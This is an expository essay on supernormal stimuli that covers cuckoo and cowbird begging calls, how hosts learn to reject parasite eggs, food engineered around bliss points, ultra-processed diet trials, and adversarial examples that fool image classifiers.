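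Other calls work on species that have never encountered the parasite. The shiny cowbird of South America has a long, trembling begging call that makes house wrens, a frequent host, bring more food. In 2013 Gloag and Kacelnik played it to great tits, a European species with no history of cowbirds, and the tits responded more to it than to the calls of their own chicks. This comes closer than the cuckoo to meeting all three conditions, but the trembling may work by sounding like many rapid calls, in which case the call should be compared with those of a large brood of tits. Red-winged blackbirds live in North America, outside the common cuckoo's breeding range, yet they brought more food in response to cuckoo calls than to the calls of their local parasite, the brown-headed cowbird.

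Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, expected a similar result from barn swallows. They worked in a reserve on the coast of north-eastern China, where the cuckoo's main host is the Oriental reed warbler. Cuckoos had laid in 62 of 373 warbler nests there. An earlier survey of 349 swallow nests found no cuckoos, but one case of parasitism was recorded each year in a nearby village from 2021 to 2024.

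The researchers fixed a loudspeaker near swallow nests with chicks about 12 days old and filmed the parents for an hour under each condition. The speaker was silent or played the calls of swallow chicks, of cuckoos from warbler nests or, in 2023, of a cuckoo from a swallow nest. They tested 17 nests in 2019, 28 in 2021 and up to 48 in 2023.

Neither kind of cuckoo call increased feeding. Males fed their chicks significantly less often during both kinds than during silence or swallow calls. Females fed less often only during the calls of warbler-raised cuckoos. Tian and colleagues suggest that males may be better at recognising foreign calls, since the brain regions that handle song are larger in male songbirds. Alternatively, they suggest, females may have made up for some of the feeding their mates stopped doing. The experiment did not test either suggestion.

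Each of the main comparisons has a flaw. The cuckoo recordings were quieter than the swallow recordings, which could explain why they drew less feeding. At 2.5 metres, the swallow calls averaged 65.8 decibels and those of the warbler-raised cuckoos 62.3. The swallow-raised cuckoo averaged 59.5, about half the sound pressure of the swallow calls. Loudness can't easily explain why cuckoo calls drew less feeding than silence, but the silent hour always came first, so the parents may have reacted to a growing disturbance at the nest. The statistical models adjusted for the order of the recordings, but they could not fully separate the effect of silence from the effect of coming first.

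The swallow-raised cuckoo calls also came from a single chick, about 20 days old, which the researchers recorded on a mobile phone. An odd result with that recording might be due to the individual, its age or the phone. The calls of the warbler-raised cuckoos are better evidence because they came from ten nests.

A more basic problem is that extra swallow calls did not reliably increase feeding either. Females fed no more during swallow calls than during silence, and for males the difference was not significant when the researchers analysed 2023 separately from the earlier years. In the reed warbler experiments, the calls of a warbler brood did increase feeding, which showed that the method could detect an increase. The swallow study lacks this check, so it is weak evidence that cuckoo calls suppress feeding. It is better evidence that the calls do not strongly increase feeding by every parent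 that hears them.

Evidence from baywings, another South American host, supports that narrower conclusion. Shiny cowbird calls are more exaggerated than those of baywing chicks, but they increased baywings' feeding no more than silence did. The calls of the screaming cowbird, a specialist that sounds like a young baywing, increased feeding as much as baywing chicks' own calls did. If baywings simply added up cues, the shiny cowbird's extra intensity should have made up for some of the mismatch. Instead, baywings seem to respond to intensity only when the call is the right kind. An exaggerated call can therefore work across species that respond to a shared cue, such as call rate, but it fails with a species that also requires a feature the call lacks.

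## How hosts learn to reject parasites, 1989 to 2026

Baywings brought no extra food in response to the shiny cowbird's exaggerated begging, but most hosts would do better to remove a parasite before it begs. Many throw foreign eggs out of the nest, and a few throw out foreign chicks, but a bird that picks the wrong egg or chick loses one of its own young.

### When rejection pays

In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve worked out how strict an animal should be when the individuals it should accept look much like those it should reject. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) explains that a stricter host ejects more of its own eggs, while a more lenient one keeps more of the parasite's. The best acceptance threshold, meaning the largest difference from its own eggs that a host should tolerate, depends on how often each error would occur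 and how much harm it would do.

Suppose removing a parasite's egg saves four chicks and removing one of the host's own eggs loses one. If the chance that an egg is foreign is q, removing it gains 4q − (1 − q) chicks on average, which is positive when q is more than one in five. A host should therefore eject some eggs that are probably its own.

The value of q depends on both how the egg looks and how common parasites are. Suppose 60 per cent of cuckoo eggs look as odd as a given egg, and 10 per cent of unparasitised clutches contain an egg that odd. If cuckoos lay in 20 per cent of nests, the chance that the odd egg is foreign is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 60 per cent, and the host should eject it. If cuckoos lay in only 2 per cent of nests, the chance is about 11 per cent, and the host should keep it. Ejecting the egg becomes the better choice when the parasitism rate rises above 4 per cent.

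Reeve's theory applies well beyond birds. Honeybees, for example, let more outsiders into the hive when nectar is plentiful and robbery harms them less. In a review, Scharf and colleagues found 45 papers that had used the theory to make a prediction, and about 80 per cent reported results that agreed with it. That is a good record, although Reeve co-wrote the review and most of the papers tested the same model out of the theory's six.

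*Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection* (2025) reports that azure-winged magpies rejected a foreign egg at 13 of 16 nests before cuckoos arrived and at all 15 nests afterwards. The difference was in the direction Reeve's theory predicts but was not significant. The magpies accepted only three eggs in total, so the experiment could hardly have detected a change in the threshold.

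Hosts also recognise more foreign eggs than they remove. *Relationships between egg-recognition and egg-ejection in a grasp-ejector species* reports that hosts left nearly 18 per cent of the experimental eggs they touched with their bills in the nest, so an accepted egg does not prove that the host was fooled.

### Learning what an egg should look like

Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995), in *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution*, tested whether great reed warblers in central Japan learn what their own eggs look like, which would let them recognise an odd egg by comparison. The birds rejected 61.5 per cent of cuckoo eggs but 94 per cent of warbler eggs painted dark brown. Nearly every female could reject an egg, so those that accepted a cuckoo egg probably found it too similar to their own.

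In one experiment, researchers replaced each egg with a dark brown one soon after the female laid it, so that she barely saw her own. Among mid-season breeders, which tend to be younger, 10 of 17 eventually rejected the brown eggs. When the researchers replaced only one egg, 12 of 13 rejected it. Early breeders, which tend to be older, nearly always rejected brown eggs in both versions.

Twelve females sat on a full clutch of brown eggs, and the researchers then gave each of them back one of her own. Three of the four early breeders threw out all the brown eggs within 36 hours. Only one of the eight mid-season breeders threw them out, and she took more than 72 hours. The early breeders were older and had probably learned to recognise their own eggs in an earlier year, so they needed only a reminder.

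A second experiment gave mid-season females more time with their own eggs. Of 32 females tested at their first nest of the season, 22 rejected an egg painted light brown. The researchers let other females incubate a normal clutch, then removed it, and 20 of 22 rejected the painted egg when they nested again. A few weeks of maturing could explain this difference, but not the result of the first experiment, which compared females at the same stage.

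None of the young females that had incubated only brown eggs rejected their own egg when it was returned, although they should have if young females simply learned whatever was in the nest. They may have learned what their own eggs looked like in the short time before the swap, or they may be born with a preference for eggs of roughly the right kind.

More recent work also suggests that hosts can reject parasite eggs without having their own in view. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* (2025) reports that these warblers rejected most poor imitations even before they had begun to lay. They accepted every egg from another Oriental reed warbler, perhaps because the risk of throwing out one of their own was too high.

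*Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* (2023) confirmed in an experiment that American robins' earlier encounters with foreign eggs change how they respond to later ones. In the paper's evolutionary model, more learning led to stricter hosts and to parasite eggs that more closely matched the hosts' own.

Lotem and colleagues argued that young females accept cuckoo eggs because their own eggs vary. A female that judged the whole clutch by her first egg might throw out a darker one that was also hers. Their model compares the costs, and a simplified version uses the numbers from the earlier example. If p is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg and e is the share of nests in which a female would pick the wrong egg, rejection pays when

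4p(1 − e) > (1 − p)e

When 2 per cent of nests are parasitised, rejection stops benefiting hosts once females err in about 8 per cent of nests. This limit rises to 26 per cent when 8 per cent of nests are parasitised, and to 50 per cent when 20 per cent are parasitised.

Parasitism in the study area ranged from 8 to 21 per cent a year, so young females there would have to misjudge at least a quarter of their nests for acceptance to be the better choice. Nobody has measured their error rate, but a quarter seems high. The argument is stronger if the warblers' behaviour evolved under the lower parasitism rates found elsewhere in Japan. That is plausible, since observers had seen no cuckoos in the study area 30 years earlier.

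### Egg patterns as signatures

When hosts remember their own eggs, a female benefits from laying eggs that differ from her neighbours', because a parasite's egg that matches one female's clutch will not match another's. Her egg pattern works as a signature. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* (2021) explains that a signature should vary a lot between females but very little within a clutch, and reports that hosts tend to have improved one or the other.

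Stoddard, Kilner and Town (2014), in *Pattern recognition algorithm reveals how birds evolve individual egg pattern signatures*, used a computer program to compare the shape and orientation of the markings that make up an egg's signature. In theory, a good signature is repeatable, distinctive and complex. The researchers found that a recognisable signature need not be all three, and that different hosts had evolved effective signatures in different ways.

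An egg signature also carries more information if its parts vary independently. If colour, spot size and spot darkness each come in two forms, independent variation gives eight kinds of egg, compared with only two if the three always vary together. Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, measured nine such traits and found that the eggs of parasitised species carry more information than those of unparasitised species.

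Hosts can use signatures to reject even an excellent mimic's eggs. The African cuckoo lays in the nests of the fork-tailed drongo, and its eggs cover the same range of colours and patterns as the drongo's. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, found that a statistical classifier could identify an egg's species correctly only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by guessing.

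They then swapped one egg in each of 114 drongo nests for another drongo's egg, choosing similar eggs where they could. The drongos rejected 76. From these results, the researchers predicted that drongos would reject 93.7 per cent of real cuckoo eggs, but only 35.9 per cent if every drongo and every cuckoo laid the average egg of its species. These percentages are uncertain, because they depend on 28 cuckoo eggs and a model that explained about 30 per cent of the variation in the drongos' behaviour. But the difference is large, and the two predictions differ only in whether they include variation between females.

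A signature is hard to exploit by exaggeration because the drongo's response depends on how much an egg differs from her own. She is most likely to accept an exact match, and less likely to accept an egg that differs in any direction, whether it has more spots or fewer. By contrast, a higher call rate draws more food, and the same exaggeration can work on many parents. A cuckoo can still fool a drongo by mimicry, but its egg has to match that particular female's.

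Some hosts respond less evenly to differences in egg colour. Scharf and colleagues describe an experiment in which chalk-browed mockingbirds rejected eggs browner than their own more often than bluer ones. An egg could therefore differ from the mockingbird's own and still be accepted if it was bluer.

### Distinct types of egg

A strict threshold for rejecting eggs normally catches more parasites but also makes hosts reject more of their own eggs. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a host that largely avoids this trade-off, the zitting cisticola. It is one of several small warblers that the cuckoo finch parasitises in southern Zambia. Its eggs come in six distinct types, with few intermediates. They are blue or white, with blotches, pale speckles or dark speckles.

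The researchers put another female's egg into 90 cisticola nests. The cisticolas rejected 51 of the 52 eggs that differed in type from their own and accepted 35 of the 38 that matched. Only one female rejected one of her own eggs. Judging by these responses, cisticolas should accept about 15 per cent of real cuckoo finch eggs. The tawny-flanked prinia, whose eggs vary without clear types, should accept about 35 per cent.

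Distinct egg types help because a female can set her threshold in the gap between them, where there are few eggs to misjudge. If the types are equally common, a random foreign egg matches hers one time in six. The study covered only four host species, so something else about cisticolas may contribute, but greater strictness alone would have made females accept fewer foreign eggs and reject more of their own.

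Parasites respond to these defences. *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* (2023) compared photographs of prinia and cuckoo finch eggs from 1970 to 2020. The cuckoo finch's eggs evolved rapidly but remained imperfect mimics because the prinia's eggs were changing too. Cuckoo finches also lay repeatedly in the same nest. Prinias become less likely to reject foreign eggs as the share of those eggs in the nest rises, even though prinias compare eggs with a remembered template.

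### Why hosts that reject eggs accept chicks

A common cuckoo chick looks nothing like a warbler chick, yet Davies notes that even hosts that reject odd eggs never reject the cuckoo chick. In 1993 Lotem proposed that learning works well for recognising eggs but would be disastrous for recognising chicks.

A host female whose first clutch contains a cuckoo egg also sees several of her own eggs, so at worst she learns to accept both kinds. But a cuckoo chick throws everything else out of the nest, so if one hatches in her first brood, it is the only chick she sees. If she learned from it what a chick should look like, she would reject her own chicks in every later brood.

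A simple calculation shows how bad this would be. Let p again be the share of nests with a cuckoo, V the value of a brood of the host's own, and b the value of rejecting a cuckoo chick. A learner has a chance of 1 − p of learning correctly, and then gains b in each later nest that has a cuckoo. She has a chance of p of learning the wrong chick, and then loses V in each later nest that doesn't. Her average gain per later nest is

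(1 − p)p × b − p(1 − p) × V = p(1 − p)(b − V)

Learning benefits the host only if b is larger than V, however common cuckoos are. b is almost never larger, because the host's own brood is already dead by the time it can reject the cuckoo chick, so rejection saves only the time and effort of raising the cuckoo. The argument is much weaker for parasites that grow up alongside the host's chicks, since the host then sees some of its own young in every brood.

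Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, objects that the argument depends on recognition being learned. In many species, even first-time breeders reject foreign eggs, and a bird born with a rough idea of what its own chicks look like could not learn to recognise the wrong ones as its own. Grim prefers an explanation based on rarity. A host that rejects nearly all parasitic eggs seldom meets a parasitic chick, so there is little selection for recognising one. Among the drongos, for example, cuckoos lay in about 17 per cent of nests and the hosts accept about 6 per cent of the cuckoo eggs, so a cuckoo would hatch in at most about one nest in a hundred.

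### Hosts that reject chicks

Grim's explanation predicts that hosts that reject chicks will mostly be hosts that fail to reject eggs. The superb fairy-wren of Australia fits this prediction. *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour* puts its ejection rate for model eggs that look unlike its own at only 10.6 per cent, but Langmore and colleagues reported in 2003 that fairy-wrens desert some nests containing a lone bronze-cuckoo chick. By then the cuckoo has killed their brood, but deserting the nest lets them breed again sooner.

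Gerygones, another group of small songbirds, act earlier. Grim describes two studies in which researchers filmed parents picking up live bronze-cuckoo chicks and dropping them out of the nest, in time to save their own young. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* (2018) reports that fan-tailed gerygones in New Caledonia ejected all 15 cuckoos that hatched, each within 24 hours. They never ejected a cuckoo egg, which also fits Grim's prediction.

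These gerygones seem to recognise the parasite by sight. Other hosts may use its calls, or signs unrelated to its appearance. A chick is more likely to be a cuckoo if it is alone in the nest or needs feeding for longer than the host's own young ever do. But such signs can mislead, since a host's own brood sometimes shrinks to a single chick.

Chick rejection may be more common than it seems. Grim points out that few researchers have followed parasitised nests until the chick leaves, and some hosts might stop feeding a parasite only near the end of its time in the nest.

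### The cost in wrongly rejected young

The hosts with the best defences judge an egg or chick by how well it matches their own, instead of by how strongly it displays some attractive cue. Many generations of parasites have also given them negative examples, much as engineers do when they train a reward model on inputs designed to fool it. This protects only one response, so a warbler that inspects its eggs carefully can still overfeed a cuckoo chick.

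| Host | What it received | Foreign young accepted | Own young rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great reed warbler | Cuckoo eggs | 30 of 78 | In under 14% of unparasitised nests |
| Fork-tailed drongo | Other drongos' eggs, often similar | 38 of 114 | In 6 of 114 nests |
| Zitting cisticola | Other cisticolas' eggs | 36 of 90 | In 1 of 90 nests |
| Fan-tailed gerygone | Cuckoo chicks | 0 of 15 | None seen |

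The acceptance figures aren't comparable because some of these hosts faced much harder choices than others. The figure for warblers rejecting their own eggs is an upper limit, since it counts every unexplained disappearance as a rejection. The drongo and cisticola figures come from nests with a foreign egg, so they don't measure how often these birds reject their own eggs in nests without one.

A great reed warbler that mistakenly rejects one of its own eggs loses relatively little. Nests that had lost one egg produced 3.0 fledglings on average, compared with 3.9 from undisturbed nests, while nests where the host accepted a cuckoo egg produced none. Mistakes with chicks can do more harm. In one of the two gerygone studies Grim describes, parents often ejected their own chicks, and a fairy-wren that wrongly deserts its nest loses the whole brood.

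## Food designed to be eaten, 1970s to 2026

A food company can change a recipe in a week and ask people which version they like best, whereas parasitic birds need many generations to evolve a more effective signal, which gives their hosts time to evolve defences. *What Big Food really doesn’t want you to know about ultra-processed snacks* (Ong, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a young American accused Kraft Heinz, Coca-Cola, Nestlé and eight other companies of deliberately engineering "addictive" products. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett had already applied the term "supernormal stimulus" to modern food (Harvard Gazette, 2010).

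### The bliss point

From the 1970s on, the American psychologist Howard Moskowitz helped make the search for better recipes systematic. In the simplest case, a developer makes several versions of a product that differ only in sugar, and a panel of tasters rates each one. The developer then fits a curve to the ratings and chooses the sugar level at its peak. A product-development text from the New Zealand Institute of Food Science and Technology calls the ideal amount of a single attribute, such as sweetness, the "bliss point".

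Suppose a panel rates a dessert from 0 to 100, and the ratings fit this curve, where s is the percentage of sugar:

liking = 20 + 8s − 0.4s²

The dessert scores about 46 with 4 per cent sugar, 60 with 10 per cent and 46 with 16 per cent, so the bliss point is 10 per cent.

The best amount of sugar may depend on the amount of fat, so developers also vary several ingredients together. The ratings then form a surface instead of a curve. Drewnowski and Moskowitz (1985), in *Sensory characteristics of foods*, reviewed the use of this response surface method on real foods. With f as the percentage of fat, the surface might be:

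liking = 20 + 8s − 0.4s² + 2f − 0.1f² + 0.1sf

The best dessert without fat scores 60, and the best without sugar scores 30. If the last term were missing, the best mixture would have 10 per cent of each and score 70. With the last term, each ingredient adds more to the score when there is more of the other, which moves the peak to 12 per cent sugar and 16 per cent fat, with a score of 84. Fruit has hardly any fat and meat has hardly any sugar, so both lie near the edges of this surface. A mixture of sugar and fat can therefore score higher than either food, even though liking for each ingredient has a peak.

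The fitted curve is a proxy for the tasters' judgment, and it can be wrong for recipes nobody has tasted. Gacula's *Sensory Optimization in Research and Development* therefore explains how to avoid extrapolating beyond the tested range. If the curve predicts that people will prefer a sweeter recipe, the developer can make it and ask the panel again. But tasters, like the people who rate chatbots' answers, can only report a judgment. They rate how much they like a mouthful, not how much of the product they would eat in a month or what it would do to them.

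### Why liking rises and then falls

Some tastes have no bliss point for some people. *Relationships between Intensity and Liking for Chemosensory Stimuli in Food Models* reports that a large panel's liking rose and then fell as saltiness increased, but kept rising as sweetness increased. An earlier study of sweetened milk, however, had found that liking peaked at 10 per cent sugar.

Differences between people explain some of this disagreement. In *Liking of Sweetness and Amount of Accidental Swallowing*, six of the ten men tested generally liked solutions more as they got sweeter, three liked an intermediate sweetness best, and one liked them less as they got sweeter. People who prefer an intermediate sweetness tend to like about 0.25 moles of sugar per litre best, according to *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes*. This is about 86 grams per litre, a little less than in ordinary cola.

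A fall in liking as a taste gets stronger suggests that a second response works against the first. Salt is the clearest example, because too little and too much are both dangerous. Staddon's argument about what selection never tested would therefore predict that liking for salt peaks, and that liking for sweetness keeps rising if very sweet food seldom harmed anyone. The large panel's ratings fit this prediction, but the ratings of people whose liking for sweetness peaks do not.

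Other ingredients can move the peak. Liking can peak at a higher sugar level in a bitter food, and the chocolate pudding in *Phenol-Rich Food Acceptability* pleased the widest range of tasters at 119 grams of sugar per kilogram. Liking for fat may have no peak. *The battle over "food addiction"* cites a study in which sugar increased people's liking for high-fat food and the researchers found no upper limit for fat.

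### Fat and carbohydrate together

In *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward* (DiFeliceantonio, Coppin and colleagues, 2018), participants in a brain scanner saw pictures of familiar snacks and bid money for the chance to eat them. They bid more for snacks with both fat and carbohydrate than for equally liked snacks that had the same calories but mostly one of the two nutrients. Parts of the brain that help to assign value also responded more strongly to the snacks with both.

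The snacks had equal calories, so the combined ones replaced some carbohydrate with fat instead of adding fat. Suppose a snack with only carbohydrate is worth 80 cents and one with only fat is worth a dollar. If the two nutrients contributed to value independently, a snack with half of each would be worth 90 cents. A bid above a dollar means that fat and carbohydrate interact, as sugar and fat do in the last term of the dessert formula.

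In *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021) repeated the auction with American snacks, all in portions of 120 calories. Participants could bid up to five dollars against a computer. The 30 people of healthy weight again valued snacks combining fat and carbohydrate more than adding the separate effects of the two would predict, but they bid significantly more for these snacks only when compared with the carbohydrate snacks, not the fatty ones. The 30 people with overweight or obesity showed no effect. This is some evidence against the idea that the response explains obesity, although a rich diet might have weakened the response in people who once had it.

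Bids also depend on more than nutrition. Tang, Fellows and Dagher (2014) found that Canadians bid more for foods with more calories per gram, whatever they believed about the calories. The Americans in the later study bid less for such foods, apparently because they cost less in shops. Rats, which know nothing about prices, also respond to the combination of fat and carbohydrate. In *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats*, well-fed rats ate about as much of a mixture of the two as of potato crisps, but less of either alone.

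### Trials of ultra-processed diets

In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) measured how much 20 adults ate while living on a hospital ward for four weeks. Each participant spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers matched the food offered on the two diets for calories, fat, carbohydrate and fibre, served twice as much as people needed, and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked.

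People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on it and lost the same amount on the other diet. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day, so the excess might have shrunk further in a longer trial. The ultra-processed diet also had slightly less protein, and Hall and colleagues calculated that eating more to make up for this could explain at most half of the extra calories.

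The term "ultra-processed" comes from NOVA, a classification that sorts food into four groups by the nature, extent and purpose of its processing. The ultra-processed group consists of industrial formulations, usually with additives, and includes sweets, many breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread. Critics consider the system too imprecise to support dietary advice. The label also covers many properties at once, which is a bigger problem for testing whether exaggerated features make people eat more. In the 2019 trial, the solid food in the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 calories per gram, compared with 1.06 in the unprocessed meals, and people ate it 17 calories a minute faster. Either difference could have raised intake.

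Other trials have had mixed results. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* describes a Japanese trial in which nine men ate 813.5 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet, but the diets also differed considerably in fibre. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* describes a trial of 43 men in which calorie intake did not differ significantly between diets, although the men lost weight on the less processed one.

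The UPDATE trial tested whether processing matters when the food is otherwise healthy. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, delivered all the food eaten by 55 adults in England with overweight or obesity for two eight-week periods. Both diets followed British dietary guidelines. People lost 2.06 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. Most participants had previously eaten a less healthy diet, which probably explains why they lost weight even on ultra-processed food. The ultra-processed diet again had more calories per gram, and the researchers could not measure how fast people ate at home.

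### Energy density and eating rate

Hall designed a second trial to separate energy density (calories per gram) from "hyperpalatability". In an interview with CSPI, an American consumer group, he described hyperpalatable foods as those high in fat and sugar, fat and salt, or carbohydrate and salt. This definition depends on what a food contains rather than how much people like it, so a home-cooked potato with enough butter and salt could qualify.

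Hall (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, presented the four diets and the results from the first 18 participants, who ate each diet for a week:

| Diet | Calories from ultra-processed food | Calories from hyperpalatable food | Calories per gram, without drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 |
| Ultra-processed, low density | 81% | 55% | 1.01 |
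| Ultra-processed, high density | 80% | 56% | 1.90 |
| Ultra-processed, high density, more hyperpalatable food | 88% | 74% | 1.95 |

People ate about 1,000 calories a day more on the last diet than on the first. The step from low to high density accounted for about 630 of these. The other two steps, which changed the processing and the share of hyperpalatable food, added about 170 to 200 calories each, and neither increase was statistically significant. The hyperpalatable share rose only from 56 to 74 per cent, which limited the effect it could have. The trial ended in August 2025 with 66 people enrolled, according to BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*. In October 2025 Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that his team was still analysing the data.

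Eating rate did not differ significantly between the four diets, so density seems to raise intake even when people eat no faster. Other trials suggest that speed matters too. *Satiety responsiveness following dietary exposure to ultra-processed foods* describes a trial of two diets, both about 95 per cent ultra-processed, one of which had textures that made people eat more slowly. *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life* reports that slower textures cut intake by several hundred calories a day in a two-week trial of this design. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* found in an 11-day trial that people did not make up for the missing calories later. Softness and density are common in ultra-processed food but also occur in other foods, such as stewed fruit, which is soft, and nuts, which are dense.

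### Sweetness without sugar

A sweet taste was normally a cue for sugar, and therefore energy, but a diet drink made with low-calorie sweeteners tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy.

People partly learn what a taste predicts, so they might also learn that sweetness no longer predicts energy. Perszyk and colleagues cite experiments in which the brain's response to a drink's flavour depended on how much the drink had raised blood glucose, not on how much people liked it. If this learning continues in daily life, sweetness should become a weaker cue when it often comes without glucose. This could be harmful, because people might then fail to eat less after consuming real sugar.

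In a 2018 study that fits this account, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues found that people estimated the energy density of fatty foods better than that of foods with carbohydrate. They suggested that sweeteners had weakened the learned link between carbohydrate and energy (FoodNavigator, *Fat-carb combo intensifies brain reward signals and triggers overeating*, 2018). This is weak evidence for relearning. The study did not measure how often people ate the foods, and starch supplies carbohydrate without tasting sweet, so people might estimate its energy badly even without sweeteners. A direct test would measure the same people's estimates before and after several weeks of drinks with sweeteners instead of sugar, and again after a return to sugar.

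### Preference or appetite control

De Block and Du Laing raised a more basic objection in 2010. People may overeat sugary and fatty foods because of the mechanisms that control appetite, not because they prefer food that is sweeter or fatter than natural food.

The ward trials mostly support them. In 2019, people rated the two diets about equally pleasant, and the difference of 5 points out of 100 was not statistically significant. Interim results from Hall's second trial also showed no significant difference in pleasantness, despite the gap of 1,000 calories. UPDATE is a partial exception, because its participants rated the taste of the minimally processed food lower. Ten people dropped out on the minimally processed diet and none on the ultra-processed one.

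Equal ratings don't rule out a stronger preference, since people in the auctions paid more for snacks they liked no better. But participants in the ward trials chose only how much to eat, not which diet, and how much they ate depends on what makes a person stop eating.

*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the meals from the 2019 trial. Excluding drinks, people ate an average of 666 grams and 719 calories at an unprocessed meal, and 424 grams and 830 calories at an ultra-processed one. To keep calories equal, they would have had to eat only about 367 grams of the ultra-processed food. They made about four-fifths of that reduction in weight, so appetite control compensated for most of the extra calorie density, and the remaining fifth accounted for the excess calories.

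The mechanism that ends a meal is also a detector, and its cues probably include the bulk of the food and the time spent chewing. Dense, soft food provides less of both per calorie, so the detector fails because the signal is too weak rather than exaggerated.

### Which foods pass the test

To pass the three-part test, a food must fall outside the natural range, be preferred to the best natural food, and provide no more of whatever the preference is a proxy for.

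Sugary products do poorly on the first two conditions. Honey is sweeter than most of them, and a panel that finds a drink's bliss point compares versions of the same drink, without comparing them to honey or a ripe mango. Sweeteners clearly meet the last condition, because they supply almost no energy, but a diet drink isn't a supernormal stimulus if people like it no more than a sugary one.

Ultra-processed diets make people eat more calories. If appetite is a proxy for energy, a stronger response to dense food is correct, because such food contains more energy per gram. If appetite is a proxy for benefit to the eater, the stronger response is easier to call a mistake, because extra calories don't benefit someone who already has enough. In either case, the trials don't show that people prefer ultra-processed food to the best natural alternative.

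Snacks that combine fat and carbohydrate come closest. The auctions compared snacks with equal calories, so the higher bids did not reflect extra energy. Whether the combination lies outside the natural range is less clear than it seems. Medical Xpress' *Foods combining fats and carbohydrates more rewarding* (2018) reports that natural foods high in both are very rare, and gives the example of a doughnut with 11 grams of fat and 17 of carbohydrate. Human milk has about 4 grams of fat and 7 of sugar in every 100 grams. Brunstrom and colleagues measure how evenly a food's energy is split between the two with an index:

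blend = 1 − |2x − 1|

Here x is carbohydrate's share of the energy from fat and carbohydrate. At 9 calories per gram of fat and 4 per gram of carbohydrate, the doughnut scores 0.81 and human milk 0.88. Breastfed infants therefore get a more even blend than the doughnut's, though a much more dilute one, so the doughnut is unnatural only in its concentration.

The auctions also compared the combined snacks with other snacks, not with the best natural foods. A stricter version would let hungry people bid for doughnuts, honey, ripe fruit and roast meat, in portions that had equal calories and that they believed cost the same. If the doughnuts drew the highest bids, they would meet the condition that no food has yet clearly met.

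## Image classifiers and inputs outside their training range, 2013 to 2026

A classifier is much easier to test than an animal's appetite, because a researcher can give it any picture, natural or artificial, and read its scores. Since 2013, researchers have used this to find many pictures that classifiers score far too highly. Only a few of them look like exaggerated versions of real objects.

Classifiers usually report their scores as percentages that add up to 100. The network raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each category's score and divides the result by the sum of the results for all categories. Researchers call this percentage the network's confidence. With two categories, the formula is the logistic function that reward models use, so the percentages depend only on the gap between the two scores.

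### Photographs classified as ostriches

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used an algorithm that adjusted all of a picture's pixels together to look for the smallest change that would make a classifier give the picture a wrong label of their choice. They found such a change for every picture they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although each looked just like the original. The average change was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Szegedy and colleagues called these altered pictures adversarial examples.

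Random changes to an image cause far fewer errors than changes found by the algorithm. The network still classified 51 per cent of handwritten digits correctly after so much random noise was added that people could hardly read them. The algorithm's changes were about one-sixteenth as large, yet the network classified none of those digits correctly. A smaller network misclassified 20.3 per cent of digits altered to cause errors in another network, but made no errors on digits with larger random changes. Some altered digits even caused errors in networks trained on entirely different digits, so the weakness is not an accident of one network's training.

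Most adversarial examples are not supernormal stimuli. A photograph of a lorry that has been altered so that a classifier labels it "ostrich" contains no ostrich, so it meets the last condition of the three-part test. But it lies barely outside the familiar range, and the algorithm that alters it only has to make "ostrich" the top label, not make the picture score higher than the best photograph of a real ostrich. The altered photograph is therefore closer to a mimic, though people cannot see its resemblance to an ostrich.

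### Many small pushes

Szegedy and colleagues thought that adversarial examples lay in rare "pockets" among ordinary pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation, which starts from a classifier that only adds up its inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ...

Here each x is the brightness of a pixel and each w is its weight. Suppose the score is the lead of "ostrich" over "lorry", and there are 10,000 pixels whose weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.05 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score by only 0.0005 on average, but together they raise it by 5. If "ostrich" started 2 points behind, it ends 3 points ahead, and the network's confidence in it rises from 12 to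 95 per cent.

With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, the same pushes would add just 0.05 to the score. The score would also typically move by only about 0.05 if the attacker chose at random whether to brighten or darken each of the 10,000 pixels, because most of the pushes would cancel out. This explains why heavy noise did so little harm to the digits.

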